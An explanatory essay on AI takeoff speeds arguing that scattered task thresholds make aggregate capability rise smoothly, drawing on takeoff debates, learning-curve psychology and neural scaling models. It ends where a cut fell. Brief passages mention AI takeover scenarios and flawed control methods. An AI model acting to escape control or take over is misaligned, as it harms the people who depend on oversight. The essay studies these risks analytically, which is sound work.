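# Why overall AI capability can rise smoothly when single tasks flip suddenly

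## The argument and what it is meant to answer

AI systems could come to match people at most intellectual work either gradually or suddenly. If overall capability climbs steadily, systems that can do half of what people do will appear well before systems that can do nearly all of it. If it jumps, one more improvement after a long run of systems with limited uses will produce a system that does almost everything. Researchers who study the future of AI have argued over this for years, usually under the name "takeoff" or "discontinuous progress". One reply to those who expect a jump is that AI may fail at a given task for years and then suddenly succeed, but tasks differ in how capable a system must be before this happens, so the total that AI can do rises gradually.

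### Why a threshold might cause a jump

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that probably no "mechanical brain" would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", and that the step from no very good machine to a great many would then be very short. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people across most kinds of work), quotes him. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, publicly debated whether AI would advance this suddenly. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share some 95% of human DNA but achieve far less than humans. *Will AI undergo discontinuous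 progress?* (Martin, 2020) quotes the passage in which he took this as a light hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

Yudkowsky's gear stands for a missing ingredient. If nearly all hard tasks need it, AI fails at all of them until it has that ingredient, then starts succeeding at them together. Competition with people could have a similar effect without that ingredient, because an employer has little use for a system slightly worse than the staff but good reason to buy one slightly better. A system good enough to improve AI might also set off a feedback loop. Martin doubts that the loop alone makes a jump, since a slightly weaker system would already speed up research by a slightly smaller amount. The argument for a jump must also assume that systems just below some level gain almost nothing from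 trying to improve themselves, while systems just above it gain much more.

### Terms, and a way to measure a jump

A system's *capability level*, c, is a single number for its overall ability. This is a simplification, because real systems are strong at some things and weak at others, but it puts all tasks on one scale. A task's *threshold* is the capability level at which systems go from mostly failing at it to mostly succeeding. The threshold is sharp if success rises over a narrow range of c, and soft if it rises over a wide one. *Spread* is how widely task thresholds vary, and *clustering* means that many of them lie at or near the same level. Each task has a *weight*, such as its share of all wages, and the *aggregate* is the weighted share of tasks that a system can do.

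*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI speeding up AI research, uses a similar picture. It measures capability as the share of tasks that AI has automated. A single task length, measured in human working time, separates the tasks a model completes at a given reliability from those it does not. The paper also notes that nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI now does. Any plot of the aggregate therefore relies on a sample of tasks, and the shape of the curve depends partly on which tasks are included.

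Economic output is different from overall capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), their reason is that meaningful impacts depend on long-term diffusion. That could be true even if overall capability jumped, so it is a separate argument from the one about scattered thresholds.

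The usual way to measure the size of a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group extends the earlier trend and calculates how many years early an advance came. Suppose some metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the advance came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and a jump of more than 100 years a large one.

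Large jumps do happen. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. The group studied 38 trends, picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that each produced a clear break equal to more than a century of progress. The two AI cases in the collection look small by comparison. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, put error rates less than ten years ahead of trend, though that trend had only two years of data. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 put chess performance ten years ahead of trend either. The largest chess step the group singles out, in 2007, was equal to a bit over five years of progress.

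### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each task flips: as capability rises past the task's threshold, systems go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.
2. Different tasks flip at different capability levels, and the levels scatter widely.
3. No single task carries much of the total weight.
4. Capability itself advances in small steps.
5. Therefore the aggregate rises gradually.

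The conclusion follows from the premises by simple addition. When capability rises a little, the aggregate increases by the combined weight of the tasks whose thresholds lie in the range just crossed. If no short range holds much weight, that increase is small. Someone who expects a jump can accept this reasoning and still dispute the four premises, which are all empirical and not equally secure.

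The argument grants premise 1, that single tasks flip suddenly, but does not need it. Where success on a task rises gradually instead, the total is even smoother. Whether tasks flip is an open question. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) tests it with data on paid work, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a continuing debate over whether new abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers measure them.

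The argument depends mostly on premise 2. There is good evidence that thresholds differ. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom used a language model. The model helped them a great deal on tasks within its capability, but on a similarly hard task beyond its capability, consultants who used it did worse than those who didn't. So two tasks that look equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of a model's capability level. This shows that the thresholds are not all in one place, but not how far apart they are. Overall capability could still jump if a large group of thresholds were close together, even if many others were spread out on either side.

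Premise 3 depends in part on how one divides up the work. "Do AI research" can count as one heavy task or as hundreds of light ones. Dividing the work more finely makes the premise easier to satisfy, but if the pieces flip together, it only moves the difficulty to premise 2. Fifty light tasks with a common threshold move the aggregate exactly as far as the one heavy task they replace.

Premise 4 concerns the developers. If a company trains a model with ten times the computing power used for its predecessor, capability may rise a lot between the two releases, even if the task thresholds are spread perfectly evenly along the scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes increases of that size over existing models as rare but not unheard of. It also warns about new ways of getting more out of finished models, such as better software around them. Someone outside the laboratory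 could discover such a method and raise the capability of systems already in wide use.

### Early versions

In February 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed the known arguments for a jump. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explained that the group did this because the debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence was in private conversations. One of the arguments is the "human-competition threshold". It holds that in a world people dominate, going from not quite competitive with them to slightly better could be enough for a step change in the value AI generates, even if there is no naturally special level of intelligence.

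AI Impacts gives two answers. First, people vary in skill, so "competing with humans" isn't one level. Second, there is unlikely to be a threshold even against one particular person, because that person does a variety of tasks and the gap between human and machine varies from task to task. This second answer is the averaging argument applied to one person's work. It doesn't apply when someone must hire either the person or the machine for the whole job. AI Impacts says it would change its mind if there were evidence that the human range is very narrow on some mental ability that matters everywhere, which would be evidence of the clustering described above.

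On the same page, AI Impacts considers "payoff thresholds", where smooth technical progress suddenly becomes much more useful, as when slightly better boats can at last reach the next island. Its reply here relies on higher spending rather than averaging. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, up to nearly a hundred times the cost of an ordinary gun, and buyers would get a much better weapon at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts admits that it does not know how well the evidence supports this theory, beyond the case of nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

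Christiano (2018) gives a different argument for the steady view in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay dated the same day as Grace's. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. His argument is about successive versions of a whole system, whereas the averaging argument is about individual tasks.

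Martin supplied the link between them two years later. He wrote that nearly all technologies consist of many smaller innovations. Each may switch quickly from not working to working, but a plot of overall usefulness against effort looks continuous because a technology can usually give fairly good results with some of the pieces missing. His example of the normal case is guns. The arquebus of the 15th century hit harder than a crossbow but fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and rifles followed, and no single invention accounted for the improvement.

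Martin allows two exceptions. The first is a technology that cannot work at all until every piece is in place, such as the fission bomb. The second is a technology that so few people are working on that a small group can make several breakthroughs in quick succession and leave everyone else behind. He puts powered flight mostly in the second group, though he grants that little lies between a glider and an aeroplane in any case. The second exception is a failure of premise 4, and Martin thinks it does not fit AI, since anything so valuable will attract effort. He therefore takes the two camps to be disagreeing about the first exception, that is, whether general intelligence resembles a rifle or a bomb, and he does not claim to settle the question.

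A recent version of the argument, in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concerns the subproblems that researchers work on. When thousands of people try to improve something, their work splits into many streams. If progress in one stream can substitute for progress in another, the total is a sum of partly independent contributions, and a leap in one hardly shows. If the streams all need each other, solving one only exposes the next bottleneck. The paper names threshold effects as the most compelling objection, since some level of coherence in reasoning might unlock qualitatively different abilities all at once. It replies that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps in them have been rare. That is a reasonable starting estimate, but it is weak evidence about this particular threshold.

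### One hundred tasks

Suppose there are 100 equally weighted tasks, each with a sharp threshold at one of ten capability levels. In the first case, ten tasks have their threshold at each level. In the second, 60 tasks have their threshold at level 6, and the thresholds of the other 40 are spread over the remaining nine levels.

| Capability level | Scattered: tasks that flip | Scattered: aggregate | Clustered: tasks that flip | Clustered: aggregate |
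|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 9% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 4 | 13% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 5 | 18% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 4 | 22% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 60 | 82% |
| 7 | 10 | 70% | 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 4 | 91% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 4 | 100% |

In both cases, each task fails until capability reaches its threshold, then succeeds. Thresholds also differ between tasks in both cases, and in the clustered case they still cover all ten levels. The cases differ in the share of the weight at level 6. An observer at level 5 in the clustered case would have seen five small, regular gains and no sign that the next would be larger.

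Now suppose each level takes a year. The clustered aggregate gains 22 points in the first five years, or 4.4 a year. At that rate, the 60 points gained at level 6 would have taken almost 14 years instead of one, so they arrive about 12.6 years early, which just qualifies as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. If each level takes a month, the same cluster arrives about 12.6 months early and falls far short of qualifying, although people would have much less time to react. Measuring jumps in years therefore understates them when progress is already fast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* avoids this problem by defining a jump relative to inputs, meaning computing power, data and research effort.

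### What the argument does not claim

The premises don't specify how long progress takes, so the change shown in the table's scattered column could take a century or a summer. Google DeepMind's plan assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs, but explicitly does not assume that it is smooth over time. If AI takes over AI research, Google DeepMind sees a significant chance of a large jump in capability in a short time, because research effort would rise sharply. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates the distinction with two drawings of a cliff, one a true step and the other a very steep but unbroken curve, which look alike from a distance.

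A gradual rise can also be dangerous. Martin takes "continuous" to rule out sudden leaps by apparently useless systems, but says that continuous progress can still be fast and hard to reverse. Developers could settle on a flawed method for keeping AI under control and discover the flaw over a couple of years, too late to develop another. Grace thought some group or system could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered it less likely.

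Smooth progress makes only overall capability easier to forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even where the overall score is roughly predictable, and it treats surprises as tolerable only while they stay small, rare and narrow. A translator who wants to know when AI will be able to do her job needs to know where a handful of thresholds lie, and she can learn very little about that from the overall trend.

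## How scattered thresholds add up to a smooth curve

Give every task i a threshold θᵢ and a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. If thresholds are sharp, a system at capability level c can do exactly those tasks whose thresholds lie at or below c. The aggregate is therefore

A(c) = Σ wᵢ, summed over all tasks i with θᵢ ≤ c.

Statisticians call a function like A(c) a cumulative distribution. It starts at 0, never falls, and reaches 1 at the threshold of the hardest task. The share of adults no taller than a given height works the same way, with people in place of tasks.

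The same construction appears in economics and in the theory of neural networks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. They write Φ(I) for the share of tasks below an "automation index" I, where I corresponds to c. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as roughly the total frequency of the skills the model has not yet learned. This is 1 − A(c), with frequencies as the weights.

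A(c) is flat between neighbouring thresholds, and at each threshold it jumps by the total weight of the tasks that share it. In the clustered case of the hundred tasks, for example, it jumps 60 points at level 6. If a thousand equally weighted tasks all have different thresholds, A(c) rises in a thousand steps of a tenth of a percentage point each, which look like a smooth line on any ordinary plot.

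The aggregate can rise smoothly whenever the tasks' thresholds are spread out, even if they are not statistically independent. Suppose each task is a slightly longer version of the one before, and each threshold lies exactly 0.01 above the last. Anyone who knows one threshold can then work out all the others, so they are completely dependent, yet the aggregate rises in small, even steps. Independent thresholds can still all fall within a very narrow range, which makes the aggregate rise abruptly. Dependence prevents a smooth rise only when it makes thresholds coincide, as it would if many tasks required the same missing skill.

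### Spread and speed

Time has not come into it yet. Let f(c) be the density of thresholds at c, meaning the weight of the tasks per unit of capability around that level. Then

growth of A per year = f(c) × growth of c per year.

The aggregate can therefore rise quickly over a stretch either because the thresholds there are close together or because capability is rising quickly. A plot of the aggregate against time cannot show which.

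The way tasks are spread along the difficulty scale can by itself strongly affect how fast the total rises. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) models the automation of work with tasks that vary in "intricacy" from 0 to 1, following a lopsided Beta(2,5) distribution that is densest at 0.2. The boundary between automated and human tasks moves from 0.09 in 2025 to a little over 0.30 in 2045, and the automated share rises from 10% to 60%. Another advance of the same size, to about 0.51, would add only about 30 points, because the boundary would already have passed the most crowded part of the scale. The dates come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real jobs, but any hump-shaped distribution would produce the same kind of slowdown.

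For a general rule, let the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation s, and let capability rise at a constant speed v. A tenth of the weight lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, and another tenth lies more than 1.28 above it. To go from 10% to 90%, capability must cover 2.56 standard deviations, which takes

2.56 × s / v.

We can choose the unit of capability so that c rises by one unit a year, which makes v = 1. If s = 2, the share of all tasks that AI can do takes 5.1 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If s = 0.2, it takes about six months. In the fastest month, the aggregate rises 1.7 percentage points with the wide distribution and 16.5 with the narrow one. Both curves are smooth because no two thresholds coincide, even though the narrow distribution makes the rise ten times as fast.

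The time from 10% to 90% depends mostly on s / v, the ratio of spread to speed, because the multiplier is similar for differently shaped distributions. It is 2.56 for a bell curve, 2.77 for thresholds spread evenly over a fixed range, and 2.20 for an exponential distribution, which has its peak at the easy end and a long tail of hard tasks.

Korinek and Suh make the same point with scenarios that add economic assumptions. In all of them, the logarithm of the automation index rises by a constant amount each year. Two scenarios put an upper limit on how complex human tasks can be and spread the tasks evenly, on a logarithmic scale, up to that limit. The automated share then rises in a straight line until no task is left. Korinek and Suh set the limit so that this takes 20 years in their baseline scenario and five in their aggressive one, to match the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of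 deep learning, gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Machines improve at the same rate in both scenarios, and automation finishes sooner in the aggressive one only because the tasks span a narrower range of complexity.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) works through four scenarios of this kind. Its "business-as-usual" scenario has no upper limit on task complexity, so the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero. A fourth scenario mixes the two kinds of distribution, so that a large block of tasks is automated quickly and a long tail of hard ones remains. The paper concludes that the path of output and wages depends critically on how complex the tasks are and how fast AI progresses. Nobody has measured s for the whole of human work, so the choice between 20 years and five is an assumption about its value.

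### Progress in releases

Users see capability rise in steps, because models are released months apart. Suppose releases come every six months and each raises c by 0.5, which keeps the average speed at one unit a year. The table shows four releases across the middle of the distribution.

| Capability relative to the middle | Aggregate when s = 2 | Aggregate when s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 35% | below 0.1% |
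| −0.25 | 45% | 11% |
| +0.25 | 55% | 89% |
| +0.75 | 65% | above 99.9% |

Each release flips about 10% of tasks with the wide spread, but with the narrow one the third release alone flips about 79%, even though the developers' third step was exactly as large as their second.

Whether that third release is a jump by AI Impacts' measure depends on how far back the earlier trend line starts. Five years before the second release, the aggregate in the narrow case was almost zero, so a straight line over those years rises about 2 points a year. At that rate, the third release makes about 37 years of progress in six months, well inside the range that AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. A line through only the two releases before it is far steeper and puts the same advance about three years ahead of trend, which does not qualify.

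Whether a step in capability counts as small therefore depends on the spread of the thresholds. A step of 0.5 is a quarter of a standard deviation when s = 2, but two and a half standard deviations when s = 0.2. If the developer had published ten intermediate versions, each 0.05 better than the last, none would have flipped more than about 10% of tasks, even with s = 0.2. The improvement would still have taken six months, but users would have had some warning along the way.

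### Unequal weights

The total score can still jump if one task has much more weight than the others. Suppose the score combines 61 tasks, one with 40% of the weight and the other 60 with 1% each. The score rises by 40 points when the heavy task flips, however widely the thresholds are scattered.

A convenient summary is the effective number of tasks,

N = 1 / Σ wᵢ².

For n equally weighted tasks, N is n. Here the squared weights add up to 0.16 + 60 × 0.0001 = 0.166, so N is 1/0.166, or about 6. The 61 tasks give about as much averaging as six equally weighted ones would.

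Suppose each threshold is an independent draw from one smooth distribution. The actual aggregate will deviate from the smooth curve, typically by 50 points divided by the square root of N at the halfway point. That is 5 points with a hundred equal tasks and about 20 with the lopsided 61. This calculation depends on independence, though the basic argument did not. N also limits the largest step that any single task can cause, since no weight can exceed 1/√N. With an effective number of 100, no task can carry more than 10% of the total weight, while an effective number of 6 allows a single task to carry about 41%.

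N counts tasks regardless of where their thresholds are, so tasks that share a threshold have to be grouped before N is calculated. The hundred equal tasks in the earlier table give N = 100 in both the scattered and clustered cases. When they are grouped by level, N drops to 10 in the scattered case, one for each level, and to 2.6 in the clustered case.

Real weights are probably far from equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes toy models in which skill frequencies have a heavy tail, with a few very common skills and many rare ones, and a model learns the common ones first. Suppose there are a hundred skills, and the k-th most common is 1/k as frequent as the most common. The effective number is then about 16. The most common skill carries 19% of the weight, the second 10%, and the third 6%. The aggregate rises in large jumps at first and then more smoothly, because the skills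 learned later each add little. If the most heavily weighted tasks were instead the hardest, early smoothness would be a poor guide to how the curve ends.

### Soft thresholds

Few tasks go from certain failure to certain success at one exact level of capability. Suppose the chance of success on a task rises along a cumulative normal curve centred on its threshold, with standard deviation τ. The larger τ is, the softer the threshold. The aggregate is then the weighted average of these chances.

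If the thresholds themselves follow a normal distribution, the result is simple. One can treat softness as luck. On each attempt, the system succeeds if its capability exceeds the threshold plus a random amount with standard deviation τ. The threshold plus the luck is a sum of two normal quantities, and as long as the two are unrelated, their variances add. So the aggregate is again a normal curve, with standard deviation

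√(s² + τ²).

Softness in individual tasks can only widen the overall curve, so clustered tasks produce a jump only if each one is also sharp. When softness is small compared with the spread, it has little effect. With s = 2 and τ = 0.5, the total spread is 2.06. When softness is large, it can smooth out even tight clustering. With the earlier narrow spread of s = 0.2, giving each task a softness of τ = 2 stretches the rise from 10% to 90% from six months to 5.15 years.

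Different values of s and τ can produce the same aggregate, so the formula can't be used to recover them from the aggregate alone. Suppose the measured aggregate has a standard deviation of 5. If s = 5 and τ = 0, every task flips instantly, and different tasks flip years apart. If s = 0 and τ = 5, all tasks have the same threshold and improve slowly together. A mix such as s = 4 and τ = 3 is also possible. All three cases give exactly the same aggregate at every level of c, so more data about the aggregate can't distinguish them. We should expect a smooth total whether tasks flip sharply at scattered levels or never flip at all, and finding out which is true requires looking at single tasks.

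### What psychologists learned from averaged learning curves

For decades, psychologists also inferred the shape of individual curves from their average, though their curves showed animals and people improving with practice rather than task performance improving with capability. *Slow or sudden*, a review written for neuroscientists, traces the warnings back to Krechevsky, who insisted in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying "the actual individual as an individual". Researchers instead moved towards studying large groups of small animals and averaging their curves. The averaged curves rose gently, and the review gives averaging as one reason researchers came to think of this kind of learning as slow and gradual. Estes pointed out in 1956 that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average.

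Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who had to sort items into two categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner guessed, getting about 50% correct, until a moment of insight, and was right nearly every time after that. The insight came at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The average of the 50 records rises gradually, even though every learner improved suddenly.

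Hayes had proposed a remedy in 1953, which he called the backward learning curve. The researcher lines up the records at the point where each learner first meets a criterion and holds it, rather than at the start of training, and then averages them. When Smith and Ell did this with their simulated learners, using a criterion of 83% correct, the sudden step reappeared.

They then applied the method to real people. In one experiment, participants sorted striped patterns that differed in the width and tilt of the bars, and a simple rule gave the right answer. When each person's results were lined up at the point where they met the criterion, accuracy averaged 56% before that point and 97% after it. Of that gain, 40 points came between two successive blocks, within a dozen trials. A second experiment, with rectangles of varying size and density, gave 55% before and 96% after. People who learn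 a rule of this kind do seem to learn it all at once.

Lining up records at a criterion can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump through chance alone. Any block at or above 83% that came just before the criterion would have counted as part of the successful run, so the blocks before it look worse than they should and the blocks after it look better. Smith and Ell tested for this by simulating 676 learners, setting each one's true ability before and after the criterion and running each 10,000 times. Only learners whose true ability also jumped by about 40 points produced scores like those of the human participants. The alignment therefore did not create a false jump in this data, though it could with noisier performance or a smaller true change.

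Animal data fit the same pattern, though less neatly. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals in several kinds of conditioning experiment in 2004 and concluded that most go abruptly from a low level of responding to their final level. Harris followed their suggestion and fitted a separate curve to each rat in an experiment where the animals learned to approach a food tray. Many rats did nothing for a good while, and then their responses increased relatively gradually. So even the record of a single animal does not always show a sudden step.

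Harris also found that a quite different model fitted each rat equally well. In that model, the strength of learning grows smoothly from the first trial, but the rat responds only once the strength passes a threshold. A rat could therefore start responding late even though it had been learning steadily, just as in the averaging argument a single task can flip suddenly while c rises smoothly.

The problem arises even when the thresholds are gradual. Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates it with five people of different ability whose errors increase with problem difficulty at an identical rate, and describes naive averaging as clearly the wrong strategy in such a case. The average curve is flatter than any of the five because, by the variance formula, differences in ability add to the width of each person's own curve.

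### The same problem with AI systems

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, offers an unusually clean test of how uneven progress on single tasks adds up. The tasks cover software engineering, science, mathematics, office work and games, and each of five AI models worked on every task in three separate 12-hour runs. The experiment tracks scores against working time rather than model capability, so it does not test how thresholds are spread along c. The curves for single tasks varied widely and included steady gains, long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs. In one run, where a model had to reconstruct the first published gravitational-wave signal, the score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, and only 27 of the 224 submissions improved the best score by at least a tenth of a point.

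The average of the records across all 134 tasks almost perfectly follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. The researchers also averaged smaller numbers of tasks and found that the fit improved steadily from one task to 134, which is direct evidence that combining jagged records produces a smooth curve.

However, the smooth overall curve reveals little about what produces it. *EdgeBench* offers a theory in which the score on each task consists of many small units, each either locked or unlocked. Every unlocked unit helps to unlock others, so progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow at the end. This theory gives the right overall curve only if the halfway points of different tasks lie close together. Scattered thresholds would instead produce an S-shape because the halfway points lie apart. If the logarithms of the times at which units unlock followed a normal distribution,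 the result would be a log-probit curve. *EdgeBench* also fitted this curve, with a typical error of 0.398 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390 for its preferred curve. That difference is too small to show which mechanism is at work, and *EdgeBench* prefers its curve partly on theoretical grounds.

Success on one task at one capability level can itself be an average, because training the same kind of model several times from different random starting points gives different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, on small artificial tasks, performance may jump abruptly within a single series of models of growing size while the distribution of results across training runs changes gradually. Averaged over runs, success on such a task rises gradually. A company that trains its largest model only once gets one result from that distribution, and cannot tell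 from it whether another run would have succeeded too.

### Changing the scale

Capability has no natural unit, so c could be computing power, the logarithm of computing power, or a test score. Switching between these scales stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others, which changes the slope of A(c).

*EdgeBench* shows how large the effect can be. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models it tested, averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Progress appears to slow more sharply when measured per hour than per doubling of time. The gain between hours four and eight was less than a third of the gain between hours two and four on the hourly measure, and about three fifths of it per doubling.

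*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the extreme choice of measuring capability by the share of tasks that a system can do. If no thresholds coincide, A(c) is then a straight line by definition, and the claim that it "rises smoothly with capability" has no content. Because the scale is a choice, a spread of 0.2 also means nothing until the unit is fixed, which is why the earlier examples used a year's progress as the unit. The curve of A against time avoids this problem, as does the share of tasks that flip between a particular model and its successor, because both describe actual systems and neither uses a capability axis.

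If two tasks have the same threshold, any system that can do one can do the other, and changing the scale used to measure capability cannot produce a system that does only one of them. In the clustered case of the hundred tasks, if capability is measured by the share of tasks done, systems could score 22% or 82% but nothing in between.

This holds only if the new scale distinguishes different levels of capability. On a test that is too easy, several systems of quite different strength get full marks and therefore the same c. Every task that the strongest of them can do and the weakest cannot will then seem to flip at that c, and the plot will show a jump caused by the test.

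## Abrupt skills and smooth totals inside neural networks

Developers train a language model to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, 3 for a probability of one eighth, and 0 for certainty. The loss that researchers plot is the average over many tokens.

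This average falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured it for Pythia, a family of open language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Over the six smaller sizes, loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083, so ten times the parameters cut it by about 17%. The largest model did not fit this pattern. Such a curve, called a power law, has no steps. Yet some abilities seem to be missing from small models and present in larger ones. Part of that impression may come from how benchmarks score answers, but small networks do learn certain artificial tasks in sudden steps. Michaud and colleagues proposed one explanation for both the steps and the smooth curve.

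### Deriving the power law

The quantization model rests on three assumptions. First, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Second, networks learn the most useful quanta first, meaning those that help with the most predictions. Third, how often quanta are useful follows a power law, in which the k-th most common one helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α.

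Suppose also that each token depends on only one skill, and that every skill saves the same amount of loss on its own tokens. A network that has learned the first n skills still pays the full price wherever a later skill is needed. The loss it could still remove is therefore proportional to

Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k > n, which is roughly n^−α / α.

That is the power law. It is also the 1 − A(c) of the previous section, with n as the capability level. Dividing the k-th skill's frequency by everything still unlearned at that point gives the share of the remaining loss that this skill removes:

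k^−(α+1) ÷ (k^−α / α) = α / k.

With α = 0.5, the 10th skill removes about 5% of the remaining reducible loss and the 1,000th removes about 0.05%. Both are equally abrupt for the tokens that need them, but only the 10th would show on a plot of total loss. As in the earlier example of a hundred skills, the biggest steps come at the start. The first skill removes 38% of all the reducible loss, and the first ten together remove 76%.

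Two more assumptions relate the number of learned skills, n, to network size and the amount of training data, which developers control. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, and loss falls as size to the power −α. If the network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, rare skills need much larger datasets, and loss falls as the amount of data to the power −α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, using ten times as many parameters cuts the removable loss by 68%, while using ten times as much data cuts it by 54%.

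Training time gives the same exponent as data if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The model then learns the 11th skill after 15% more training than the 10th, and the 1,001st after 0.15% more than the 1,000th. On the usual logarithmic axes, the steps become narrower as well as lower.

The result doesn't depend much on every skill reducing the loss by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues tried other rules, including one in which rarer skills reduce it more, and got exact power laws or curves close to them.

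### Tests on parity puzzles

To test whether real networks learn this way, Michaud and colleagues built a puzzle that requires skills they knew in advance. The network receives a string of 100 random bits and a label marking which of 500 subtasks it faces. Each subtask has its own three bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network isn't told which bits matter. Finding only two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4.

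The experimenters trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different points, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, and the mean loss followed a smooth power law.

The theory's qualitative picture held up, but its predictions about timing were less accurate. Halving a subtask's frequency should have doubled the time needed to learn it, but increased it by a factor of only about 1.75. Loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, not the predicted 0.29. Because the experimenters chose the frequencies themselves, the test also can't show whether ordinary text has the structure the theory assumes.

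Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much the scatter in learning times smooths the average loss. They used 64 parity subtasks of two bits each, again with unequal frequencies. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop in the median subtask. More common subtasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

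In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two parities. The loss on one such task fell to a plateau when the network learned the first parity, and fell again when it learned the second. Performance on a task that needs several skills can therefore improve in steps, and with enough small steps its curve would look gradual.

### Why a single skill appears abruptly

The quantization model assumes that skills are all-or-nothing without explaining why. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues supply a mechanism in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). They write each skill's strength as the product of two adjustable numbers, as in a two-layer network. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so both hardly move while they are tiny. As they grow, they speed each other up until the skill is complete.

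With a suitable unit of time, a skill of frequency p that starts at a share r of its full strength reaches, at time t, the share

1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−pt)).

If r is one thousandth, the skill reaches 10% of full strength after 4.7 units of pt and 90% after only another 4.4. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

The solvable model has the parity functions built in, whereas a real network must discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues added one constant to account for this and fitted it to a real two-layer network training on a single skill. With that constant fixed, the formula predicted when each of five skills would appear in a network learning all of them. Similar calibrations worked for dataset size and network size. Making these predictions is a harder test than fitting a power law after the fact, though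 learning five parity skills is very different from learning language.

Whether skills emerge abruptly depends on the model's layers. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this behaviour with that of a linear model without a hidden layer, in which every skill starts improving at once and only the speeds differ. With the same power-law frequencies, the sum of those gradual curves still falls as time to the power −α/(α+1), because the exponent comes from the frequencies, not the shape of the individual curves. A smooth power law is therefore no evidence that the underlying skills are abrupt.

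In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that, for one kind of problem, a network can produce the same pattern even if nobody builds the skills in. Their two-layer network has to reproduce a sum of many components, each of which depends on a different direction in the input. It learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on new examples.

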